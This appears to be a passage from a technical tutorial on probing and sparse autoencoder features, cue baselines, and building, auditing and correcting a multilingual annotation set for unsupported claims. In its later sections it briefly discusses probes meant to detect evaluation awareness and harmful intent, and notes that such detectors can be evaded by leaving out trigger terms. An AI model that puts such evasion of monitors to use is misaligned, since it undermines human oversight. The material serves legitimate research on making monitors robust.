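where $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{a})$ is the list of feature activations. The last term supplies whatever the token alone predicts, which leaves the features free to encode context. Fewer than 5% of features in the new SAEs were strongly active on a token shown by itself. The researchers also rated 20 features per SAE without knowing which SAE they came from. Average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for one type of SAE, but 20 features is a small sample.

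Later counts are far lower, mainly because they use a stricter definition. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a feature only if its second-highest activation is at least 30% below its highest and at least 60% of its top 20 tokens are forms of one complete word. Only 364 of the 294,912 features in their GPT-2 SAEs qualified, and 91% of the 364 were in the first layer. (They report 1.48% because they divide 364 by the number of features in a single layer's SAE.) Dooms and Wilhelm worked mostly on a later layer and also counted features that several tokens share.

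Cho and colleagues then switched off single-token features, which they selected by a related method. This lowered the model's score for the matching token in 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer of one model. Such features therefore often affect the model's output, but it is a mistake to name them after a behaviour that merely tends to accompany the token.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for that mistake in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each SAE, they took the 100 features that best separated worked-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the tokens that most activated each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the model, layer and data. That range includes weak responses and uses each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting tokens. In the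 14 settings they describe in most detail, 23% to 66% of features responded strongly.

For the features that hadn't responded, Gemini 3 Pro wrote ordinary text intended to activate them and paraphrased real reasoning so that it wouldn't. None of the 248 features tested this way passed. A feature that is right most of the time could still fail, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. Ma and colleagues also allow that reasoning may be spread over many features. Still, if web text with a few inserted words can activate a feature, that feature is poor evidence of where a model reasons.

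Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tried to avoid the problem by averaging activations over 32 to 512 tokens before training the SAE. One task was to detect backtracking, such as trying another road when the first is blocked. A passage can describe this without the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance" involves no backtracking. With the cue words removed, their best SAE for this task found 66% of the backtracking, while two SAEs trained on single tokens each found less than 5%. However, an average over at least 32 tokens can't show where the backtracking starts, so this approach doesn't suit token attribution.

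### Control tasks

A probe may also memorise which words usually have which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily it can do so. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. The only way to predict these labels is to recognise the word and remember its label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

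$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, giving a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network could memorise almost any assignment of labels, its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Linear probes were also slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

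Some studies shuffle each token's label separately, which misses this type of memorisation because it breaks the link between a word and its label. Control tasks keep that link, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents them as a standard baseline.

Control tasks have known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that real words can be ambiguous, as "love" is both a noun and a verb, while words in a control task never are. The best solution to the control task is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. This complicates comparisons between layers. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), token identity is hardest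 for a linear probe to extract in the middle layers. Selectivity may therefore be higher there simply because the words are harder to recognise.

Selectivity also does not measure whether the real labels correlate with particular words. In the biographies, a highly selective linear probe could still get its AUROC of 0.71 by detecting years.

### Tests that separate a cue from the behaviour

Checking whether scores follow wording, position or length requires a baseline that uses only that cue. The simplest baseline for token identity scores each token by the share of its training occurrences that have the label 1. If "02" had that label in 30 of 40 cases, it scores 0.75 wherever it appears in the test set. A position baseline uses the share of training tokens with that label in each tenth of a text, and a length baseline uses the share in texts of similar length. A classifier that combines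 these cues with the neighbouring words should be the standard for comparison because it is harder to beat. If the study takes the highest score in each span, the baselines should too, since long spans have more chances of a high score.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a user's request requires. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time, and three baselines that used only the text were right 83% to 86% of the time. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the baselines' fell to between 36% and 39%. The probe evidently relied partly on wording, but it also used information that the baselines lacked. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that only 5.3% to 7.7% of its probes' errors closely followed lexical cues.

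Testing on held-out words rules out plain memorisation. Hewitt and Liang note that on their control task, no probe can do better than chance on words absent from training. It is best to hold out whole words or numbers, because a tokeniser may produce the same "02" from both 1902 and 2002. Similar words also have similar activations, so a stricter test would train on names and test on years. Repeated problems can leak in the same way. When Subhnil and colleagues split their data by attempt instead of by problem, 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with the training data. For the smaller model, a key difference between two types of failure was then 0.085 instead of 0.037.

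Minimal pairs keep the wording constant while the label changes. Suppose novelist A was born in 2002 and novelist B in 2005:

| | "born in 2002" | "born in 2005" |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist A | true | false |
| Novelist B | false | true |

Each name and each year occurs in one true and one false sentence, so the error can only be detected from the combination of name and year. If a score adds a value for the name to a value for the year, the scores of the two true sentences have the same sum as the scores of the two false ones, so it can't rank both false sentences above both true ones.

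*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises a test. These probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in both format and context. The paper varies format and context separately in a two-by-two design and finds that the probes largely follow the format. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites a finding that training on pairs that separate format from context recovers a genuine signal. A probe that fails on minimal pairs may therefore have been trained on the wrong data, and the model may still hold the information.

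Interventions test whether the model uses what the probe detects. Some labels, such as those based on altered partial products, already depend on an intervention. For other labels, experimenters can push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but almost any large push changes it in some way. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared their directions with 20 random ones of equal size. Their directions scored 40.0% on a measure of recovered accuracy, while the random ones averaged 31.7%. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as theirs, so the 40.0% score is weak evidence that the model uses the directions they found.

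### When a cue is good enough

A detector can be useful without tracking the model's reasoning. In the biographies, a fact-checker who checks only the years finds 60 of the 80 invented details with half the work. Subhnil and colleagues' probe for final answers didn't beat the text features by the required margin, but adding its score to those features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. Someone building a monitor would probably accept that improvement whatever its source.

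The cue still has to predict the label in the text that the detector will process. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) shows that probes for harmful intent can react to sensitive biological terms in legitimate questions. Suppose a term appears in 90% of malicious requests and 5% of harmless ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 95% of the requests that contain the term are malicious. In a biology laboratory where 1% of requests are malicious and 60% of the harmless ones contain the term, only 1.5% of the requests that contain it are malicious. People who want to evade the detector can also leave the term out.

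If a word list performs as well as the probe, the word list takes less compute, is easier to inspect, and works on models whose activations are not available. Neither is enough to support a claim about mechanism. A study can show that a model has an internal signal for invented dates only if the score differs between a true "2002" and a false one.

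## Building and repairing an annotation set

Suppose a team wants to train a probe that flags unsupported claims while a model answers questions from supplied documents. The team collects 2,500 answers each in English, Turkish and Japanese, plus 2,500 Python programs and the documentation for the libraries those programs use. A language model will do most of the labelling, and people fluent in each language will write the rules and check the results.

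### Defining the behaviour

The team calls a claim unsupported if the supplied documents neither state nor imply it. A true claim that the documents don't contain is therefore labelled 1, so a probe trained on these labels isn't a detector of falsehoods. This definition gives every annotator the same evidence. If they searched the web instead, they would probably find more about an English claim than about a Turkish one, which would make the Turkish labels less accurate.

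Most of the guidelines deal with edge cases:

| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The claim is true, but the documents don't contain it | Unsupported |
| A wrong result follows validly from an earlier mistake | Mark only the earlier mistake |
| The error is a missing word or a missing check | Label the sentence or function, not its tokens |
| Turkish "2002'de" ("in 2002") has the wrong year | Mark "2002" and leave out the suffix |
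| A Japanese answer gives the year as Heisei 14, and the document has 2002 | Supported, because they are the same year |
| A program calls a function that the library doesn't have | Mark the function's name only |
| A program introduces a new variable | Not a claim |

Annotation guidelines also need a rule for guesses. Under the guidelines in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a fabricated claim is a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, but a wrong answer given with clear uncertainty is an ordinary error. Two annotators who labelled responses from 17 models under these guidelines reached a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98. They also had verified answers to check against, so the high agreement is only partly due to the clear rule.

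The rule is harder to apply across languages. The Turkish verb "doğmuş" can mean "was born" or "was reportedly born", and the Japanese phrase for "I think" is often used only to be polite. The team gives hedged claims a separate verdict, with examples in each language, so later users can count them either way.

### Running a pilot

Two annotators independently label 40 answers from each of the four groups. The team then compares which errors both found, how closely the spans match and whether the verdicts agree, because each kind of disagreement needs a different fix. If both Turkish annotators find the same wrong years but one includes the suffixes, the guidelines need another example. If one Python annotator marks an invented function and the other also marks every line that uses its result, they are applying the rule about inherited mistakes differently.

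After revising the guidelines, the team repeats the pilot on new answers, because agreement on the old ones would partly reflect the annotators' memory of discussing them. The team also uses the pilot answers to choose the annotating model, so none of them should go into the test set.

### Storing and projecting the spans

For each answer, the team stores the model's exact output text, the tokens it generated, and the name and version of the tokeniser. It stores the tokens because tokenising the text again can give a different sequence. For each span, the team records the start and end character positions, the quoted text, the verdict, the relevant passage in the documents, the annotator, and the version of the guidelines.

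Positions must refer to the unmodified text, because processing can change its length. In Python, converting the Turkish capital "İ" to lower case produces two characters instead of one. If a program lowercases an answer before searching for a quotation, every position after "İstanbul" is off by one. Programming languages also measure text length differently. The character 𠮷, which appears in some Japanese surnames, has length 1 in Python and 2 in JavaScript, so an annotation tool that runs in a web browser may count positions differently from the script that reads its output.

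A program then projects the spans onto the tokens using any overlap, after trimming spaces everywhere except in Python indentation. A parser supplies the boundaries of names and strings in code. The program checks each span in three ways:

1. Cut the text at the stored positions and confirm that the result matches the quotation.
2. If the quotation occurs more than once in the answer, confirm which occurrence the annotator meant.
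3. Join the tokens labelled 1 and confirm that they contain the whole quotation, with at most part of a token extra at either end.

A person resolves any quoted span that can't be matched to the answer's text. Until then, the team leaves the whole answer out of training, because tokens in the unmatched span would be wrongly labelled 0. The team counts failed matches separately for each group, such as each language. If 1% of quotations fail to match in English and 9% in Turkish, discarding the failures would make the model look more reliable in Turkish than it is.

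### Adding difficult negatives

A random sample may contain few of the supported claims that a probe is likely to flag wrongly, so the team adds some deliberately:

- English: obscure names and exact figures that appear in the documents;
- Turkish: supported names with several suffixes, and English technical terms;
- Japanese: dates by era, foreign names and Latin abbreviations;
- Python: real functions that programmers rarely use, and words such as `kill` with a technical meaning.

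Because support depends on the documents, the team can also build minimal pairs by editing the document and leaving the answer unchanged. In one copy of the document, the novelist's birth year is 2002, and in the other it is 2005. The answer is "born in 2002" in both cases, so a probe that separates them must be using information from the document.

The team marks all added examples in the data and leaves them out when it estimates how common unsupported claims are. It also keeps all versions of a document, including translations, together in either the training set or the test set. Baselines that use only wording, position or length show how much of a probe's score those cues could explain.

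### Auditing flagged and unflagged text

Auditors who sample only from the annotator's list of claims can't find claims the annotator missed. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their human check of 50 listed spans, so they also planted errors. The auditors in this project instead read whole sentences from both flagged and unflagged text, without seeing the labels.

Suppose the Turkish answers contain 20,000 sentences and the annotator flagged a claim in 3,000 of them. Auditors check 300 sentences of each kind:

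| | All sentences | Audited | Contain an unsupported claim | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 300 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 17,000 | 300 | 12 | 680 |

Precision is 80%. Recall is 2,400 of 3,080, or 78%. Pooling the audited sentences without weighting would overstate recall as 240 of 252, or 95%, because the audit covers one flagged sentence in ten but only one unflagged sentence in 57. Auditors also mark which words are wrong, since the annotator may have flagged the wrong claim in a sentence that contains an error.

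With only 12 misses, the true share of unflagged sentences with an unsupported claim could be anywhere from 2.3% to 6.9%, which puts recall between about 67% and 86%. The team should check more unflagged sentences to narrow this range. It also has to repeat the audit for each group, because a good result in English is weak evidence of a good result in Japanese.

### How many labels to check

Agreement on 42 of 50 labels is 84%. The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 74% to 94%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this method makes intervals too narrow for small samples. In their simulations with 100 items, a supposed 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

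$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of items and $z$ is 1.96. For 42 of 50, the centre is 0.816 and the margin is 0.101, so the interval runs from about 71% to 92%. The Wilson interval differs most from the usual one when the observed share is near 0% or 100%. If auditors agree with all 20 labels in a sample of 20, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

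For samples of a few hundred or more, a simpler formula gives the number of labels needed for a margin of $d$:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}{d^2}$$

| Margin around 84% | Labels to check |
|---|---|
| ±10 points | 52 |
| ±5 points | 207 |
| ±3 points | 574 |
| ±2 points | 1,291 |

A margin of three points in all four groups therefore takes about 2,300 labels. These numbers hold only if label errors are independent, but errors within the same answer are often correlated, for example when the annotator misreads one document. If an audit took ten labels from each answer and their errors had a correlation of 0.1, 574 labels would give only as much precision as about 300 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues find that the standard adjustment for such clusters also fails on small samples, so it is better to spread the audit over as many answers as possible.

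### Using a classifier to find suspect labels

An audit estimates how many labels are wrong, but it finds only the ones it happens to sample. To search the rest, the team can use confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for ordinary classification. It looks for labels that conflict with the predictions of a classifier trained on other examples. Wang and Mueller (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data*, apply it to token labels. In this project it would work as follows:

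1. Divide the answers into five parts, keeping all versions of a document together.
2. Train a token classifier on four parts and predict the labels of the fifth. Repeat until every token has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it.
3. Average the probabilities of the tokens within each word.
4. For each label $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability of $j$ among the words recorded as $j$.
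5. Find the labels whose probability for a word reaches their threshold. If the most probable of these differs from the recorded label, the word is suspect.
6. Rank the sentences and have a person review them from the top.

The thresholds allow for a classifier that is more confident about one label than the other. Suppose the classifier gives words recorded as unsupported an average probability of 0.60 of being unsupported, and words recorded as supported an average probability of 0.95 of being supported. A word recorded as supported is suspect if its probability of being unsupported is 0.70, since this exceeds 0.60. A word recorded as unsupported isn't suspect if its probability of being supported is 0.70, since this is below 0.95. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 would flag both words.

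Wang and Mueller compared 11 scores for ranking the sentences for review, using CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text with labelled names. Previous work had identified the labelling errors in its test set. The best score was generally the lowest probability that the classifier gave to any recorded label in the sentence. Its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision as a reviewer works down the list, was 0.40 to 0.44 in three experiments. Ranking sentences by the number of words that confident learning flagged gave 0.31 to 0.33.

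Averaging the label probabilities over each sentence did no better than counting, because the correct labels outweigh a single bad one. If 19 labels have a probability of 0.98 and one has 0.05, the average is 0.93, which is higher than the average for a sentence where all 20 have 0.90. Taking the minimum instead tends to favour long sentences, so the team should rank each language separately. For Japanese, the team also needs a unit other than the space-separated word, such as the marked claim.

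Northcutt and colleagues assume that label noise depends only on a token's true class. If the annotator instead flags nearly every obscure name, the classifier learns to do the same, and their method does not identify those labels as likely errors.

A team can also find suspect labels by adding a second annotator and reviewing the claims on which the two disagree. This takes little computation and can expose mistakes that a classifier would learn. A different model with different search tools is more useful as the second annotator than another run of the first model, but the team still needs the random audit to find mistakes that both annotators make.

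### Signals from the course of training

A classifier usually learns labels that fit a general pattern before it memorises exceptions, and many wrong labels are exceptions. Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Token-Level Metrics for Detecting Incorrect Gold Annotations in Named Entity Recognition*, compared 15 measures that might use this to detect wrong labels. Some are taken at a single point in training, such as the loss on a token. Others are calculated over all passes through the data, such as the average probability of the recorded label or how much that probability varies.

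They tested the measures on versions of the CoNLL-2003 training set with real errors from experts, crowdworkers, automatic rules and a language model. The measures that follow training worked best overall, but the results depended heavily on the type of token. The table gives the best average score for each type, using a version of F1 that weights precision more than recall.

| Recorded label | Classifier's prediction | Best score |
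|---|---|---|
| Not a name | Agrees | 0.63 |
| Not a name | Disagrees | 0.91 |
| Name | Agrees | 0.48 |
| Name | Disagrees | 0.68 |

Once the classifier has memorised a wrong label, the error is much harder to find. In the second row, flagging nearly every token scored 0.89, so almost all of the information came from the disagreement itself and the choice of measure hardly mattered.

Merdjanovska and Akbik needed clean labels to choose the measures and thresholds. They then applied these settings unchanged to German and Estonian data and still reduced noise in most cases. The project can use its audited labels to check whether the settings also work for Turkish, Japanese and Python.

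### Relabelling or filtering

The experimenters then repaired the flagged labels in two ways. Relabelling replaces a label with the classifier's prediction. Filtering, which they call masking, keeps the token as context but removes it from the training loss.

They measured the noise share as 100 minus the F1 between the recorded and the correct labels, in percent. In their detailed results, relabelling to restore missed names reduced this share by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the 13 datasets not labelled by experts. The average reduction is 2.7 points when the two expert datasets, where relabelling added errors, are included.

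The next table shows the test F1, in percent, of classifiers retrained on four of the English datasets. Distant supervision means that a program labels text using existing lists or databases.

| Source of labels | No repair | Missed names, filtered | Missed names, relabelled | Doubtful names, filtered | Doubtful names, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 90.3 |
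| Crowdworkers | 71.2 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Distant supervision | 69.7 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| Language model | 61.8 | 62.3 | 61.9 | 64.6 | 61.5 |

For missed names, relabelling beat filtering on 12 of the 15 datasets, though often by a small margin. Merdjanovska and Akbik conclude that relabelling is the more effective strategy, but this does not hold for labels from a language model, where the errors were mostly false names. Filtering the doubtful names raised F1 from 61.8 to 64.6, while relabelling them slightly lowered it. The German labels from a language model showed the same pattern.

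This matters for the project because its annotator is also a language model and may wrongly flag many supported claims. The evidence from names suggests that the team should relabel likely misses and filter out doubtful flags. Labelling unsupported claims is a different task, so the team should try both steps on a small part of the data and test the resulting probes on audited labels.

### Correct labels that repair can damage

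A classifier has trouble distinguishing rare but correct labels from errors. If few Japanese answers give dates by era, the classifier may predict that "Heisei 14" is unsupported, and automatic relabelling would then replace a correct 0 with a 1. The difficult negatives are most at risk, because the team chose them for being easy to mislabel.

In a dataset with two labels, relabelling helps only if more than half of the changed labels were wrong. On the German data labelled by experts, 14% of the tokens flagged as missed names were real errors. At that rate, changing 100 such tokens in a two-label dataset would correct 14 labels and introduce 86 errors.

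Methods also differ in how much they would remove. Those tested by Khallaf and Sharoff marked from under 1% to 43% of the same English sentences as noisy. One method, which treats examples with high training loss as suspect, flagged only sentences labelled "complex". In a random sample of the same size, about 6% would have been labelled "simple". Such a filter can change the balance between labels as well as the amount of noise.

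The team can first test any automatic repair on the audited labels and count how many correct ones it would change in each group. The team should also keep every original label beside the new one. The test set needs human review rather than automatic repair, because labels adjusted to match one classifier's predictions would favour that classifier and others like it.

### Correcting an observed rate

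The Turkish audit already gives a corrected base rate of 3,080 in 20,000, or 15.4%. Suppose the team now runs the same annotator on answers from a new model, which nobody has audited. The section on wrong labels includes an equation for the share it flags, $\tilde\pi$. Rewritten with the annotator's recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, and solved for the true rate $\pi$, that equation becomes

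$$\pi = \frac{\tilde\pi - f}{r - f}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, it requires $r$ to be greater than $f$. With the recall of 80.6% and the false positive rate of 15.8% from the audit by Obeso and colleagues, a flagged rate of 30% implies

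$$\frac{0.300 - 0.158}{0.806 - 0.158} = 0.219$$

or about 22%.

The recall and the flagged rate have to refer to the same unit, so a recall measured per sentence can't correct a rate per token. *Catching One in Five* (2026) encounters this problem with a model that checks conversations for defects. It also describes a case where the checker flagged nothing, which is almost no evidence that defects are rare when recall is about 20%.

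### When error rates differ between groups

The correction can also widen a false difference between languages. Suppose 20% of claims are unsupported in both English and Turkish, and recall is 80% in both, but the false positive rate is 5% in English and 25% in Turkish. The annotator flags 20% of English claims and 36% of Turkish ones. If the team corrects both with the average false positive rate of 15%, it estimates that 7.7% of English claims and 32.3% of Turkish ones are unsupported. The gap grows from 16 points to about 25 because the formula divides the original gap by $r - f = 0.65$.

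Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which a language model judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3.

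The judge's $r - f$, known as Youden's J, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group and the difference between groups, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. Passing that check doesn't guarantee an accurate correction, since on maths questions, where J was moderate and the difference uncertain, the shared correction still produced a false gap of several points.

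### Prediction-powered inference

If the team can audit a random sample of the new answers, it can measure the annotator's average error there and subtract it. This is prediction-powered inference:

$$\hat\pi = \tilde\pi - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\tilde y_j - y_j)$$

where $\tilde y_j$ is the annotator's label for audited claim $j$, $y_j$ is the auditor's and $m$ is the number of audited claims. Suppose the annotator flags 30% of 5,000 claims. In a further random sample of 500, it flags 150 and the auditors flag 110. The annotator's rate is too high by $40/500$, or eight points, so the corrected rate is 22%.

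A refined version, PPI++, lets the data decide how much weight the annotator gets:

$$\hat\pi = \bar y + \lambda(\tilde\pi - \tilde\pi_{\text{audit}})$$

where $\bar y$ is the auditors' rate and $\tilde\pi_{\text{audit}}$ is the annotator's rate on the same sample. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the annotator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction from recall and false positives in large samples. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues give these approximate 95% margins for the example, using the annotator error rates from above:

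| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator alone, uncorrected | 30% | ±1.3 points |
| Correction from recall and false positives | 22% | ±5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 22% | ±3.7 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight ($\lambda \approx 0.48$) | 22% | ±3.0 points |
| The 500 audited claims alone | 22% | ±3.6 points |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest margin, but its interval doesn't contain the corrected rate. The last row shows that at these error rates, the 5,000 extra labels help only with PPI++, and only slightly. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven language models judging conversations on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for corrected rates to beat the same number of human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

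Prediction-powered inference needs an audit sample with the same base rate as the new data. Suppose the team used a set of planted errors in which half the claims were wrong. The same annotator would flag 48.2% of them, 1.8 points too few, so the method would raise the new estimate from 30% to 31.8% instead of lowering it to 22%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction from recall and false positives still works when the base rate changes, provided the annotator's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it applies error rates measured on pairs that include an AI reviewer to pairs of human reviewers, and calls it plausible but untested. To allow for related errors within a document, the study computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers, and the project can resample whole answers in the same way.

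### What to publish with the dataset

A published dataset should let other researchers check the labels, convert them for another model and estimate the remaining error. For this project, that means publishing:

- the definition and full guidelines, with the edge cases for each language and for code;
- the raw text, source documents, character positions, generated tokens and tokeniser version;
- the name and version of the annotating model, its prompt and its search tools;
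- each annotator's original verdicts, including "hedged" and "Insufficient Information", beside the final labels;
- the number of quotations that the program couldn't locate, by group, and what happened to them;
- which examples are difficult negatives or minimal pairs, and how the team split the data;
- how the team drew the audit sample, with precision, recall, false positive rate and intervals for each group;
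- every label that automatic repair changed or excluded, with the method and threshold;
- for each corrected rate, the uncorrected rate, the correction method and the audit data behind it.

The audit results should include counts as well as percentages. Obeso and colleagues report counts of planted errors, which let readers calculate an interval of about 78% to 83% for their annotator's recall. Readers can't calculate an interval for its false positive rate, because they don't report the number of unaltered entities.
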